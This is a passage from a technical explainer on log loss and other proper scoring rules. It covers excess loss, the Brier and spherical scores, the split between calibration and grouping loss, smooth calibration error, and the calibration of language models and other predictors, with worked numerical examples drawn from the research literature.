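The total is the same in every row because log loss depends on the answers' probabilities, not their meaning. A forecaster who prefers an unusual phrasing can therefore have as much excess loss as one who gets the committee's decision wrong. A low excess loss limits the size of both errors, but a given excess could come entirely from either one.

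The last row also shows that a swap adds more loss than the change in meaning requires. The extra 0.0084 nats come from distorting the relative probabilities of the wordings within each group. A forecaster who lowered the probability of both ways of saying yes by a fifth, and raised both ways of saying no by a fifth, would reach the same 40% for approval and lose only 0.0204 nats.

Splitting probability wrongly within a group adds expected log loss in proportion to the group's correct probability. If the correct split is 90 to 10 and the forecaster reverses it, the error adds 1.76 nats when the group is certain and 0.018 nats when the group has a 1% chance. Even a complete reversal therefore adds little loss when it concerns what would follow from an unlikely event.

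The second row of the table groups the answers by their first word, to match how a language model's loss accumulates one token at a time. Errors about the first token add to the loss first, then errors about the second token given the first, and so on. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss can be split this way because log loss uses only the probability of what actually occurred. In the example, almost all the excess loss appears at the first token, which makes it look as though the model misjudged the answer, although it misjudged only the phrasing.

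Researchers can choose other groupings to locate a model's errors. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) compares language models with automata, simple machines that produce strings of symbols by moving between states with known probabilities. Researchers can therefore compute the excess exactly. The chain rule turns it into a sum over prefixes, and grouping the prefixes that lead to the same state shows which parts of the machine a model has learned badly.

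For ordinary language, someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers from a model, use another language model to reduce each one to a short standard form, and add up the frequencies of answers with the same form, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They find that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated over these groups when the models answer in a word or a sentence.

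The explanation proposed by Nakkiran and colleagues depends on the loss from dividing probability wrongly between meanings. Suppose a model gives its most probable meaning 70% on questions where that meaning is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all phrasings of that meaning together, to a total of 60%, would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question, by the yes/no formula. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should find such improvements if they are easy for the model to learn, which they are only if the model can predict which meaning it will give before it chooses the words. They prove parts of this argument, but the whole remains a conjecture supported by experiments.

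### Blending in another distribution

Suppose a predictor starts from the correct probabilities and blends in a fraction ε of some other distribution r, so that q = (1 − ε)p + εr. Since εr can't be negative, qᵢ is at least (1 − ε)pᵢ for every answer. Taking logarithms gives

−ln qᵢ ≤ −ln pᵢ − ln(1 − ε)

The predictor's loss therefore exceeds the correct forecast's by at most −ln(1 − ε) on any outcome, and so also on average. Blending in 1% of r adds at most 0.01005 nats, 10% adds at most 0.105, and 50% adds at most 0.69. These limits hold for any r, even one that puts all its probability on false answers.

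The increase in expected log loss reaches the limit only if r puts all its probability on answers that never occur. If r favours answers that sometimes occur, the increase from a small blend is usually much lower. For the four answers at the start of this section, blending in 1% of a forecast that gives D 100% raises D from 10% to 10.9% and adds 0.0004 nats to the expected loss.

The limit applies once to each draw from the blend, so blending whole texts adds much less loss than blending single tokens. If a language model mixes 1% of nonsense into every next-token forecast, its loss can rise by up to 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats over a thousand tokens, and it would produce about ten nonsense tokens in each text of that length. If a model is otherwise perfect but produces a text of pure nonsense one time in a hundred, its loss rises by at most 0.01 nats for the whole text, or 0.00001 nats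 per token.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, took this argument to an extreme. They imagined a model that draws 1% of its images from an excellent image model and outputs white noise for the rest. Almost all its images are worthless, but it gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives, so its log loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher per image. They credit the argument to earlier work by van den Oord and Joni Dambre.

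Theis and colleagues report that, for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of different models could differ by thousands of nats. A difference of 4.61 nats, less than 0.005 nats per pixel, is tiny by comparison, so the noisy model could easily score better than a competitor whose images all look reasonable. They also reverse the example. If the 99% consists of copied training images instead of noise, nearly everything the model produces looks perfect, and its log loss is still at most 4.61 nats worse than that of the component that makes up the other 1%. A model's log loss therefore gives little information about how its samples look, and the samples give little information about the loss.

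The argument depends on what one compares the 4.61 nats with. This is the natural logarithm of 100, so if the excellent model were available on its own, a single real image would typically favour it over the blend by about 100 to 1, and two images by about 10,000 to 1. The noise is easy to miss only when one is comparing models whose losses differ by far more, or when one divides the loss by the number of pixels.

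The blended model can also work well in use. Theis and colleagues consider giving it part of an image and asking for the rest, or for a label. The given part acts as evidence about which component is at work. The weight of the good component rises from 1% to

α = 1/(1 + 99 × r(x)/p(x))

where p(x) and r(x) are the probabilities that the good component and the noise give to the part x. If x is 10 nats more probable under the good component, α is already 99.6%, and for real images the difference is usually far larger. The noise dominates what the model produces unprompted, and the good component dominates its answers about real images. The same formula gives the bad component nearly all the weight on an input that is much more probable under r than under p. Such inputs are rare in the data, so the model's behaviour on them has little effect on its average loss.

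### Adding wrong answers and deleting right ones

The chain rule gives a lower limit on how much moving probability raises expected log loss. We can put the answers that gained probability in one group and those that lost it in another. If a total of δ moved, the difference between the groups adds at least 2δ², by the yes/no inequality in the previous section, and differences within the groups can only add to that. Moving ten percentage points therefore always raises the loss by at least 0.02 nats, but there is no corresponding upper limit.

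| Change to (40, 30, 20, 10%) | Price (nats) |
|---|---|
| Swap A and B | 0.029 |
| Move 10 points from A to D | 0.046 |
| Move 10 points from all four, in proportion, to an impossible answer | 0.105 |
| Move 9.9 points from D to A | 0.37 |
| Move all but one in a million of D's probability to A | 1.29 |
| Move all of D's probability to A | infinite |

Each change moves about ten points, and how much it raises log loss depends mostly on whether some answer loses nearly all of its probability. Giving ten points to an impossible answer raises the loss only because that probability is taken from the possible answers, here a tenth of each, as in the earlier example of the town without hail. The quadratic formula overstates the increase because it divides by the correct probability, which is zero.

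Log loss penalises deleting right answers more than adding wrong ones, which affects the compromise a model reaches when it can't match the data. Theis and colleagues fit a single bell-shaped distribution to points that form several clusters. Minimising log loss gives a wide bell that covers all the clusters and the empty space between them. Two other measures of fit gave a narrow bell that covered one cluster and ignored the rest. Jukić and Titov note that researchers call the behaviour of log loss "mass-covering" or "zero-avoiding". It occurs when a model can't fit the correct distribution, since a model that can fit it reaches the same minimum under either order of the KL divergence.

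The difference also affects how strongly training corrects each error. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradients that Jukić and Titov derive imply that the slope of the expected log loss with respect to a token's logit is qᵢ − pᵢ, the model's probability minus the correct one. If the correct probability is 10% and the model gives the token almost nothing, the slope stays close to −0.1 however small the model's probability becomes, so training keeps pushing the logit up with about the same strength. If the token is impossible and the model gives it 1%, the slope is 0.01 and shrinks as the probability falls, so the correction gets steadily weaker.

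That pressure protects an answer only if the distribution the model is trained to match contains it. Jukić and Titov gave a language model the worked solution to a maths problem and trained a copy without the solution to match its predictions. The informed model was confident about steps that were still uncertain from the problem alone. With the KL divergence in the same order as log loss, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 61% to 84% on new problems from the training source but fell from 52% to 44% on four other sets of maths problems. Jukić and Titov found that the copy had moved probability from the alternatives to the informed model's top choices. Their own method, based on distances on the sphere, raised accuracy on the other sets to about 60%. It also penalises rapid drift during training and changes how the model's weights are updated, so the improvement can't be attributed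 to the change of distance alone.

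## Would other scoring rules charge for the same errors?

Correct probabilities have the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, but which errors are worse depends on the rule. Reporting 45% for a fair coin adds 0.0050 nats to expected log loss, and reporting 0.01% for a 1% risk adds about seven times as much. Under the Brier score, the coin error is about 25 times worse than the other.

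### The Brier and spherical scores

The Brier score, or quadratic score, counts the answer that occurred as 1 and every other answer as 0, and adds up the squared gaps between these numbers and the forecast. On a yes/no question the two gaps are equal, so many authors count only one. A forecaster who reports q when p is correct then has an expected score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

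The term p(1 − p) is the lowest achievable score, as entropy is for log loss, and (p − q)² is the penalty for the error, which depends only on how many percentage points the forecast is off.

The spherical score divides the probability of the outcome that occurred by the forecast's length, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, and subtracts the result from 1. A forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain has a length of 0.735, so its score on a sunny day is 1 − 0.70/0.735, or about 0.05. If we draw the correct and reported probabilities as two arrows from the same point, the average penalty for an error is the length of the correct arrow times 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. For a small shift δ on a yes/no question, this penalty is about 1.41δ² when the correct probability is 50% and about 0.5δ² when it is near 0 or 1.

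| Correct probability | Reported probability | Log loss (nats) | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.0105 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.0074 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.000098 | 0.000050 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0009 | 0.000004 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1% | 0% | infinite | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

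The columns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column. Under the Brier score, the penalty for understating a risk of p is at most p². Calling a one-in-a-thousand earthquake impossible carries a penalty of one millionth, the same as reporting 50.1% for a fair coin. Serafini and colleagues point out that the Brier score therefore gives a better score to a forecast of zero than to any forecast more than twice the correct probability. They suggest log loss for alarm systems, where overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

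When two forecasts miss by the same number of points, log loss gives the less confident one a better score, as the two rows for 80% show. Machete proves that on yes/no questions the spherical score rates the more confident one better and the Brier score rates them equally. He recommends log loss for forecasts of drought in Britain, where too low a probability could leave water companies unprepared. For forecasts of extreme inflation he recommends the spherical score, because too high a probability could set off panic buying.

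Machete's advice on drought assumes errors of equal size in percentage points. If the correct probability is 1% and the two forecasts are 0.1% and 10%, the lower one does better under all three scores. Log loss still comes closest to what Machete wants, since it penalizes the exaggeration about 5 times as much as the understatement, while the Brier score penalizes it 100 times as much.

### When the scores pick different winners

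Serafini and colleagues examined which scores can safely rank earthquake forecasts. In one comparison, they divided a region into 10,000 bins, each covering a small area, a period and a range of magnitudes. One forecast gave every bin a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. For each possible number of bins with earthquakes, they calculated a confidence interval for the expected difference in score and declared a winner only if the interval excluded zero.

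The Brier score and log loss led to the same choices: the higher forecast if more than 12 bins had earthquakes, the lower one if fewer than 2 did, and neither otherwise. A third method had each forecaster bet against a reference forecast of five in a thousand and compared the winnings. This led to the higher forecast being chosen only if more than 24 bins had earthquakes, but the lower one if fewer than 9 did. If the higher forecast was correct, this method had a 33% chance of selecting the wrong forecast and less than a 0.01% chance of selecting the right one. In this test, using this improper method did far more harm than picking the wrong proper score could have.

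The two proper scores agreed partly because the forecasts were close together. Without the confidence intervals, the forecast with the better Brier score changes at 6.7 active bins, and the one with the better log loss changes at 6.1. Suppose instead that one forecaster expects 100 active bins, the other expects 1, and 40 occur. The forecaster who expected 100 gets the better log loss, but the one who expected 1 gets the better Brier score because 40 is closer to 1 than to 100.

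### Is log loss too sensitive to small probabilities?

The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that log loss is "too sensitive with respect to differences between very small probabilities". He called a score hypersensitive if two forecasts that give every outcome a positive probability can be arbitrarily close in straight-line distance and still differ by any amount in expected score, as they can under log loss. Selten worried that theories seldom give a good reason to put a probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference can decide which of two theories scores better.

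McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* replies that the difference hardly matters on average. In his example, a coin can land heads, tails or "other" (on its edge, or flying off into space), and "other" has a true probability of 10⁻⁵. A forecaster who reports 10⁻¹⁰ for "other" adds about 0.0001 nats to her expected loss, and one who reports 10⁻⁵⁰ adds about 0.001. The expected loss becomes large only for reports such as 10 to the power of minus one billion, and McCutcheon thinks a forecaster who reports that deserves the penalty.

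Selten and McCutcheon describe different quantities. Selten compares two theories on one body of data, where a single "other" outcome gives the theory that assigned it probability 10⁻¹⁰ a loss 11.5 nats higher than its rival's, which may decide the contest. McCutcheon averages over all possible outcomes. His defence also implies that log loss gives a forecaster little reason to correct such a mistake.

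McCutcheon treats questions with very many unlikely answers as a separate case. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, and even the most likely outcome may have a probability of only about 2⁻³⁰. A forecaster can still sensibly estimate the probability of any one outcome by multiplying the probabilities they give for each match. Selten's premise that nobody has grounds for choosing between two tiny probabilities therefore fails in such cases.

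### Symmetry and distance

Selten also objected that log loss treats two rival theories unequally. If one of them is right, he thought the wrong one should get the same penalty whichever it turns out to be, as a matter of fairness. He called this requirement neutrality. The Brier score satisfies it because (p − q)² doesn't change when you swap p and q. Log loss violates it because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Neutrality is the last of four axioms that single out the quadratic score, and McCutcheon notes that log loss satisfies the other three.

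He counters that the Brier score's symmetry depends on which questions one scores together. One forecaster gives 1/2 to event A, whose correct probability is 1/4. Another gives 1/4 to an independent event B, whose correct probability is 1/2. Their Brier penalties are equal. If each also forecasts the other event correctly, and we score the four combinations of A and B as a single question, the Brier penalties become 0.063 for the first forecaster and 0.078 for the second, although neither has made a new mistake. Under log loss the penalties are unequal from the start, at 0.131 and 0.144 nats, but adding the correct forecasts doesn't change them.

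Daniel Friedman made a related demand, which Bickel (2007) summarises in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. Friedman wanted a score to be "effective", meaning that, under some measure of distance between forecasts, a forecast closer to the true probabilities always has the better expected score. He proved that the quadratic and spherical scores are effective and conjectured that log loss is not effective under any such measure.

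Three towns with three kinds of weather are enough to show that he was right.

| Town | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 20% |

In town A, using B's forecast adds 0.82 nats to the expected log loss and using C's adds 1.04, so a distance that ranked the forecasts the same way would have to put B closer to A than C is. The same two increases occur in the other towns, because each row contains the same numbers in rotation. In town B, C's forecast beats A's, and in town C, A's beats B's. A distance is the same in both directions, so A to B would have to be shorter than A to C, A to C shorter than B to C, and B to C shorter than A to B, which is impossible. The Brier score avoids the contradiction by scoring the two wrong forecasts equally in each town.

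Robert Nau replied to Friedman in 1985 that effectiveness adds only a requirement of transitivity among distributions, and that this requirement is hard to justify. The example of the towns partly supports him, since a circular ranking of forecasts across all three leaves nobody in town A worse off. But the circularity means that "close to the correct probabilities" has no single geometric meaning under log loss, so a small excess loss can't be translated into a fixed radius around the truth.

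### Scoring only what happened

The main argument for log loss is locality, the property that only the probability of the actual outcome counts. Under the Brier score, it also matters how the remaining probability is divided. On a question with four answers, a student who gives the right answer 60% and puts the other 40% on one wrong answer has a Brier score of 0.32. A student who gives the right answer only 51% and spreads the rest evenly also scores 0.32.

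Bickel rescored five years of midterm exams from Stanford's graduate course in decision analysis, covering 1,030 students. Each exam had 15 questions with four answers each, and students assigned probabilities to the answers. Their teachers had graded the exams with the logarithmic score, and Bickel rescored them with the quadratic and spherical scores. For whole exams, the rankings were almost the same. The rank correlation with the logarithmic score was 0.991 for the quadratic score and 0.992 for the spherical score.

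The choice of score mattered much more for single questions than for an average over many. The correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic rankings fell as low as 0.906, and on one question a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class size under quadratic scoring. Bickel also found that some students would have scored at least as well as a classmate who gave the right answer a higher probability. The largest such gap in probability on any question was 14 percentage points under the quadratic score and 21 under the spherical score. The students knew the logarithmic score would apply, so the data don't show how they would have answered under another rule.

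Bickel identifies another advantage of log loss as an incentive. A risk-averse forecaster, who dislikes swings in her score, can gain by reporting probabilities closer to an even split than she believes. Under one standard model of risk aversion, he found that log loss usually distorted reports the least. On yes/no questions with fairly high stakes, the distortion under log loss was at most about three percentage points. Machete objects that real preferences need not follow that model.

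McCutcheon defends locality with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both the coin and the die may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing on six and Beatrice thinks the chance is one half. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Log loss gives them the same score, but the Brier score, with heads, six and not-six as the three outcomes, is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice. Amy does worse because of her forecast for the die.

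The same feature makes Brier scores depend on how one divides a question. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both forecasters treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both cities.

| Method | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, cities scored separately and added | 0.500 | 0.484 | Second |
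| Brier, the four combinations scored as one question | 0.750 | 0.844 | First |
| Log loss, either way (nats) | 1.386 | 1.322 | Second |

Log loss gives the same total whether a sequence of events is scored as one question or event by event, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. It is also more practical for long sequences. To score a forecast of a 63-game tournament as one question, the Brier score needs a probability for each of the 2⁶³ possible results, while log loss needs only the probability of the result that occurred.

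### The most selective score

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares scores by which predictors are optimal under each. He considers an endless series of yes/no questions and an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time. A real predictor counts as optimal for the series if its total loss never exceeds the ideal predictor's by more than some fixed amount. Vovk proves that any predictor that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under every other proper score that meets two technical conditions, as the Brier and spherical scores do, but that a predictor can be optimal under one of those other scores without being optimal under log loss.

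His counterexample is a predictor that is acceptable under the Brier score but not under log loss. It overstates the risk of an event that never happens, giving it a probability of 1/t^0.75 on day t, starting on day 2. This probability falls slowly, to 3% on day 100 and 0.1% on day 10,000. The daily Brier score is the square of the probability, and the total never reaches 1.62. The daily log loss is roughly the probability itself, so the total grows without limit, reaching about 37 nats after 10,000 days and 123 after a million.

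Vovk concludes that researchers should prefer log loss, but his test is much stricter than requiring a low average excess. After a million days the predictor's average excess is only about 0.0001 nats per day and still falling towards zero. A near-optimal predictor whose average excess settled above zero would eventually fail the test under any of the three scores.

Vovk shows that the scores he considers can differ in which predictors they accept only when predictions approach 0 or 1. Researchers often prevent this by limiting predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%, but the scores can still penalize the same error very differently. For a small error at probability p, the Brier penalty is about 2p(1 − p) times the log loss penalty. This ratio is 0.5 at 50% and 0.02 at 1%, a 25-fold difference.

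### What a second score would add

An error of δ in the predicted probability on a yes/no question adds exactly δ² to the expected Brier score and at least 2δ² to the expected log loss. If a predictor's excess log loss on such questions averages 0.01 nats, its excess Brier score is therefore at most 0.005. An error that adds almost nothing to log loss also adds almost nothing to the Brier score.

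The Brier score can still help locate the errors, however. Reporting 0.01% for a 1% risk adds about 0.036 nats to the expected log loss, and so does reporting 63% for a fair coin. The same errors add 0.0001 and 0.017 to the expected Brier score. If a better predictor is available for comparison, a large gap in log loss suggests errors at extreme probabilities when there is almost no gap in Brier score, and errors nearer the middle when that gap is also large. The Brier score also remains usable when one wrong forecast of zero makes the average log loss infinite. Vovk reports that this often happens to state-of-the-art predictors on large test sets, and he gives it as an important reason for the Brier score's popularity.

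Log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score don't take into account which answers resemble each other. Suppose damage from a storm can be nil, slight, serious or catastrophic, each with a correct probability of 25%. Moving ten points from "nil" to "slight" adds 0.044 nats to expected log loss, and so does moving them from "nil" to "catastrophic". The ranked probability score, which Machete mentions as common for ordered categories, applies the Brier formula to cumulative probabilities, which here are the chances of no damage, at most slight damage and at most serious damage. Its penalty is three times as large for the shift to "catastrophic" as for the shift to "slight", because the first makes all three cumulative probabilities wrong and the second only one. Whoever sets up the test has to supply the order, and many questions put to a language model have answers with no obvious order.

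Adding the Brier score doesn't help catch understated probabilities of rare events, because it is even less suited to this than log loss. On Parulekar and Liu's scale, a score penalizes understating a risk more than overstating it only if its α is above 3/2. Log loss has an α of 1 and the Brier score has an α of 0. Even a score with a high α can reveal understatement only if the true probabilities are known or some of the events occur. If none of them occurs, a predictor that assigned every event a probability of zero gets a better total than one that assigned the correct probabilities, whether the score is log loss, Brier or spherical.

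## How much miscalibration can survive at low log loss?

The examples so far supplied the correct probability of each event, but nobody knows it for real events. If a patient's cancer comes back, or if it doesn't, the outcome doesn't show whether her risk was 40% or 60%. Researchers can still take all the patients to whom a predictor gave a 50% risk of relapse and count how many relapsed. The predictor is calibrated if the frequency matches the forecast at every value it reports.

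A calibrated predictor can still assign everyone the wrong probability. Suppose two groups of patients are the same size, with a relapse rate of 60% in the first and 40% in the second, and a predictor assigns every patient a 50% chance of relapse. The predictor is perfectly calibrated because half of all patients relapse, but its prediction is ten percentage points off for every patient. Its excess log loss is 0.020 nats in each group, given by d(0.6‖0.5) in the first and d(0.4‖0.5) in the second.

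### The calibration part and the grouping part

Write s for the reported probability, c for the frequency of "yes" among all cases that received the report s, and p for the correct probability in an individual case. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive an identity for all proper scores, which for log loss on yes/no questions becomes

average excess = average of d(c‖s) + average of d(p‖c)

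This is because, among cases with the same report s, each logarithm ln(p/s) is the sum of ln(p/c) and ln(c/s), and likewise for "no". Since p averages to c over these cases, the second parts average to d(c‖s), and the first parts average to the remaining term.

The first term is the calibration part, which is zero if the reports match the frequencies. The second is the grouping part, which is positive whenever cases with different correct probabilities get the same report. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general consist of a calibration term and a second term, now called refinement, which contains the grouping part and the unavoidable entropy.

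| True rates in two equal groups | Reports | Calibration part (nats) | Grouping part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 50% to everyone | 0 | 0.020 |
| 60% and 40% | 55% to everyone | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% | 0.023 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% to everyone | 0 | 0.368 |
| 100% and 20% | 60% to everyone | 0 | 0.423 |

In the first and third rows, every report is off by ten points, and the excess is nearly the same. Counting relapses among patients with the same report would reveal the errors in the third row but not those in the first. The fourth row is Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example. The fifth follows an example in *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), where the patients given a calibrated 60% risk of cancer include some who certainly have it and others whose risk is 20%.

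As with the forecaster who ignored the morning sky, this loss counts as excess only if the predictor could have told the groups apart. If it couldn't, the loss is part of the entropy.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to detect part of the grouping loss without knowing the correct probabilities. They take cases with similar reports, divide them by their other features, and compare the frequencies. For example, if the cases with a report of 70% fall into two equal regions with frequencies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss for those cases is at least 0.024 nats. It may be larger, because the correct probabilities may also vary within each region. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

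### Calibration error within a given excess

Neither part of the excess can be negative, so the calibration part can't exceed the total. A calibration error of δ adds at least 2δ² nats, so if the average excess is ε nats, the average squared calibration error is at most ε/2 and the average absolute error is at most √(ε/2). An excess of 0.02 nats therefore allows an average absolute error of up to 10 percentage points, and an excess of 0.001 nats allows up to 2.2 points. Predicting 60% heads for every toss of a fair coin comes very close to this limit, since the error is 10 points and the excess is 0.0204 nats.

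An average error in percentage points gives little information about the quality of forecasts for rare events. The forecaster described earlier, who reported 1% risks as 0.01%, has a calibration error of only 0.99 points.

The limit of √(ε/2) is also hard to apply because nobody knows the excess loss ε for real data. But researchers can measure how much the loss falls when they adjust a predictor's outputs.

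### If no smooth relabelling lowers the loss

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) connects that measurement to calibration. The paper considers relabellings, which are rules that replace each report with another number based only on that report, such as the earlier correction of an overconfident model from 70% to 60%. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling can lower its expected loss.

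A real predictor is only approximately calibrated, and a neural network can't easily compute a rule that changes sharply between nearby values. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict which relabelling rules are allowed. For log loss, an allowed rule changes a report's log-odds from t to t + h(t). The shift h(t) must lie between −4 and 4, and the shifts for two reports can't differ by more than their log-odds do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected log loss that any allowed rule achieves.

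Miscalibration can be measured by the smooth calibration error, smCE. Let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, let q be the reported probability, and let t be the log-odds of q. A weighting η assigns each report a number between −1 and 1 that changes by at most ¼ per unit of t. The smCE is the largest absolute value that the average of (y − q)η(t) can take under any such weighting. For example, if all reports are ten percentage points too high, a constant weighting of 1 gives an error of 0.1.

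The theorem for log loss on yes/no questions is

2 · smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 · smCE

The left-hand inequality means that a predictor with a small gap can't have a large β. Suppose some weighting η gives an average of β. Shifting every report's log-odds by 4βη(t) is permitted, and to first order it lowers the loss by 4β × β = 4β². The curvature of log loss on the log-odds scale is q(1 − q), which is at most ¼, so the second-order term adds back at most ½ × ¼ × (4β)² = 2β². The shift therefore lowers the loss by at least 2β², so the gap must be at least that large.

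The right-hand inequality holds because log loss is convex in the log-odds. A shift h therefore reduces average log loss by at most the first-order estimate, which is the average of (y − q)h(t). Dividing a permitted shift by 4 gives a permitted weighting, so this average is at most 4 · smCE.

| Post-processing gap (nats) | Largest possible smooth calibration error |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 |
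| 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| 0.000002 | 0.001 |

Halving the guaranteed upper bound on calibration error requires cutting the gap to a quarter of its size. Błasiok and colleagues show that the constants can't be improved, using the example of a fair coin and a predictor that gives heads a probability slightly different from one half.

The gap can be zero even if the excess is large. In the example of the two patient groups, everyone gets the same report, so no rule based only on the report can separate the groups. The theorem correctly implies that the predictor is calibrated, but the 0.020 nats of grouping loss remain.

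The smoothness requirement also hides some errors that ordinary calibration measures show. Błasiok and colleagues describe a population in which half the people always have the outcome and half never do, and the predictor reports just over 50% for the first half and just under 50% for the second. If the reports are 51% and 49%, the ordinary calibration error is 49 points, and an unrestricted relabelling would remove all 0.673 nats of excess loss. A relabelling that meets the smoothness requirement can at most double the distance between the reports on the log-odds scale, which removes about 0.019 nats. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because moving each report by one point, to 50%, would make the predictor perfectly calibrated.

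The limit of 4 on the shift matters more for reports close to 0 and 1. Suppose the correct probability is 10% for half the cases and 90% for the other half, and the predictor reports one in a million for the first half and 999,999 in a million for the second. Its excess log loss is 1.06 nats. A permitted relabelling can raise the one in a million to only about 55 in a million and lower the high reports by the same amount, which reduces the loss by 0.40 nats. The measured gap can therefore be much smaller than the loss from extreme overconfidence.

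### When training removes the gap

Some models can't make the adjustments that would calibrate them. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which must make the log-odds a linear function of the input. The "no" cases have inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the "yes" cases from −1 to 3. The correct probability between −1 and 1 is therefore 50%, but the logistic regression with the lowest log loss gives values from about 19% to 81% there.

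This model has an excess log loss of about 0.08 nats, all of it from miscalibration, because every input gets a different report. Always reporting 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have an excess of 0.35 nats, all of it from grouping. Training on log loss therefore correctly selects the miscalibrated model. A more flexible model could flatten the curve in the middle and remove the calibration error as well.

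Deep neural networks can carry out a smooth relabelling with a few extra layers, so the earlier argument that training finds easy improvements applies to them too. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is heuristic, and it also requires the loss to be near a minimum on new data. Older image classifiers fitted their small training sets almost perfectly, so a low training loss didn't imply a low test loss. Language models usually train on far more data, and the two losses stay closer together.

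Nakkiran and colleagues extended the equivalence to groups of answers with the same meaning. A model is calibrated on its most probable meaning exactly when no rule of a certain kind can lower its loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the wordings of that meaning together. They ran more than 650 evaluations. For short answers from models trained only to predict text, calibration error was not correlated with accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

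Further training often changed this. Many models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained on example answers with log loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated. Asking a text-prediction model to reason step by step made it underconfident on maths problems. On the easier problems, its most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in well under 100% of the samples. These exceptions are expected if calibration comes from minimising log loss and from being able to predict the distribution of answers before writing begins.

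### Predicting where the losses will be high

The entropy of a forecast is an estimate of the forecast's log loss. For a forecast of 60%, that estimate is 0.673 nats. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) asked in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* when a second model can estimate the loss more accurately than the entropy does.

For log loss, the difference between the actual loss and the entropy is

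(y − q) × ln((1 − q)/q)

If the reports are right on average in every subgroup that the second model can recognise, including subgroups defined by the report itself, this difference averages zero in each of them, and the second model cannot predict the losses any better. If it does predict them better, its corrections must be correlated with the forecast errors y − q, so they point to cases where the forecasts are systematically too high or too low.

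The second model can have an advantage only if the forecasts fail a condition called multicalibration. This condition requires the average of (y − q)c to be close to zero for every weighting c in some chosen class, where c can depend on the input as well as the forecast q. Ordinary calibration allows only weightings that depend on the forecast. Gollakota and colleagues measure the second model's advantage as the reduction in the mean squared error of its loss estimates, compared with using the entropy. An advantage of α implies a multicalibration error of at least α/2 for a weighting built from the model's corrections. Conversely, if a weighting of this form has an error of β, one can build a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². They prove both results for losses between 0 and 1, so applying them to log loss requires limits on how extreme the forecasts can be.

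Suppose the patient groups have relapse rates of 70% and 50%, and the predictor gives everyone 60%. The predictor is calibrated, with a grouping loss of 0.021 nats. A second model that estimates the predictor's loss and can see the groups would predict an average loss of 0.632 nats for the first group and 0.714 for the second, instead of 0.673 for everyone. Seeing the groups lowers the second model's mean squared error from 0.0395 to 0.0378, about 4%. The improvement is small because most of the variation in loss comes from whether each patient relapses.

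The method fails completely in the original example, where the rates are 60% and 40% and the predicted probability is 50%. The loss is then 0.693 nats whether or not a patient relapses, so the prediction's entropy is already a perfect estimate of the loss. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest using several proper scores with blind spots at different probabilities.

Experiments tested the connection on two tabular datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about bank marketing, with 13 and 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. The experiments used six kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss predictor, with squared error as the loss to be predicted. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the worst subgroup was more badly calibrated. For the predictors that were well calibrated overall, such as random forests and logistic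 regression, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. These results support the theorem but don't show how well the method would find errors in a language model.

A loss predictor can also use information that the original predictor never had. Gollakota and colleagues mention a hospital that uses an X-ray model bought from outside and has each patient's medical history. The model may be well calibrated on every subgroup visible in the X-rays but not on subgroups defined by the history.

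### What recalibration has gained

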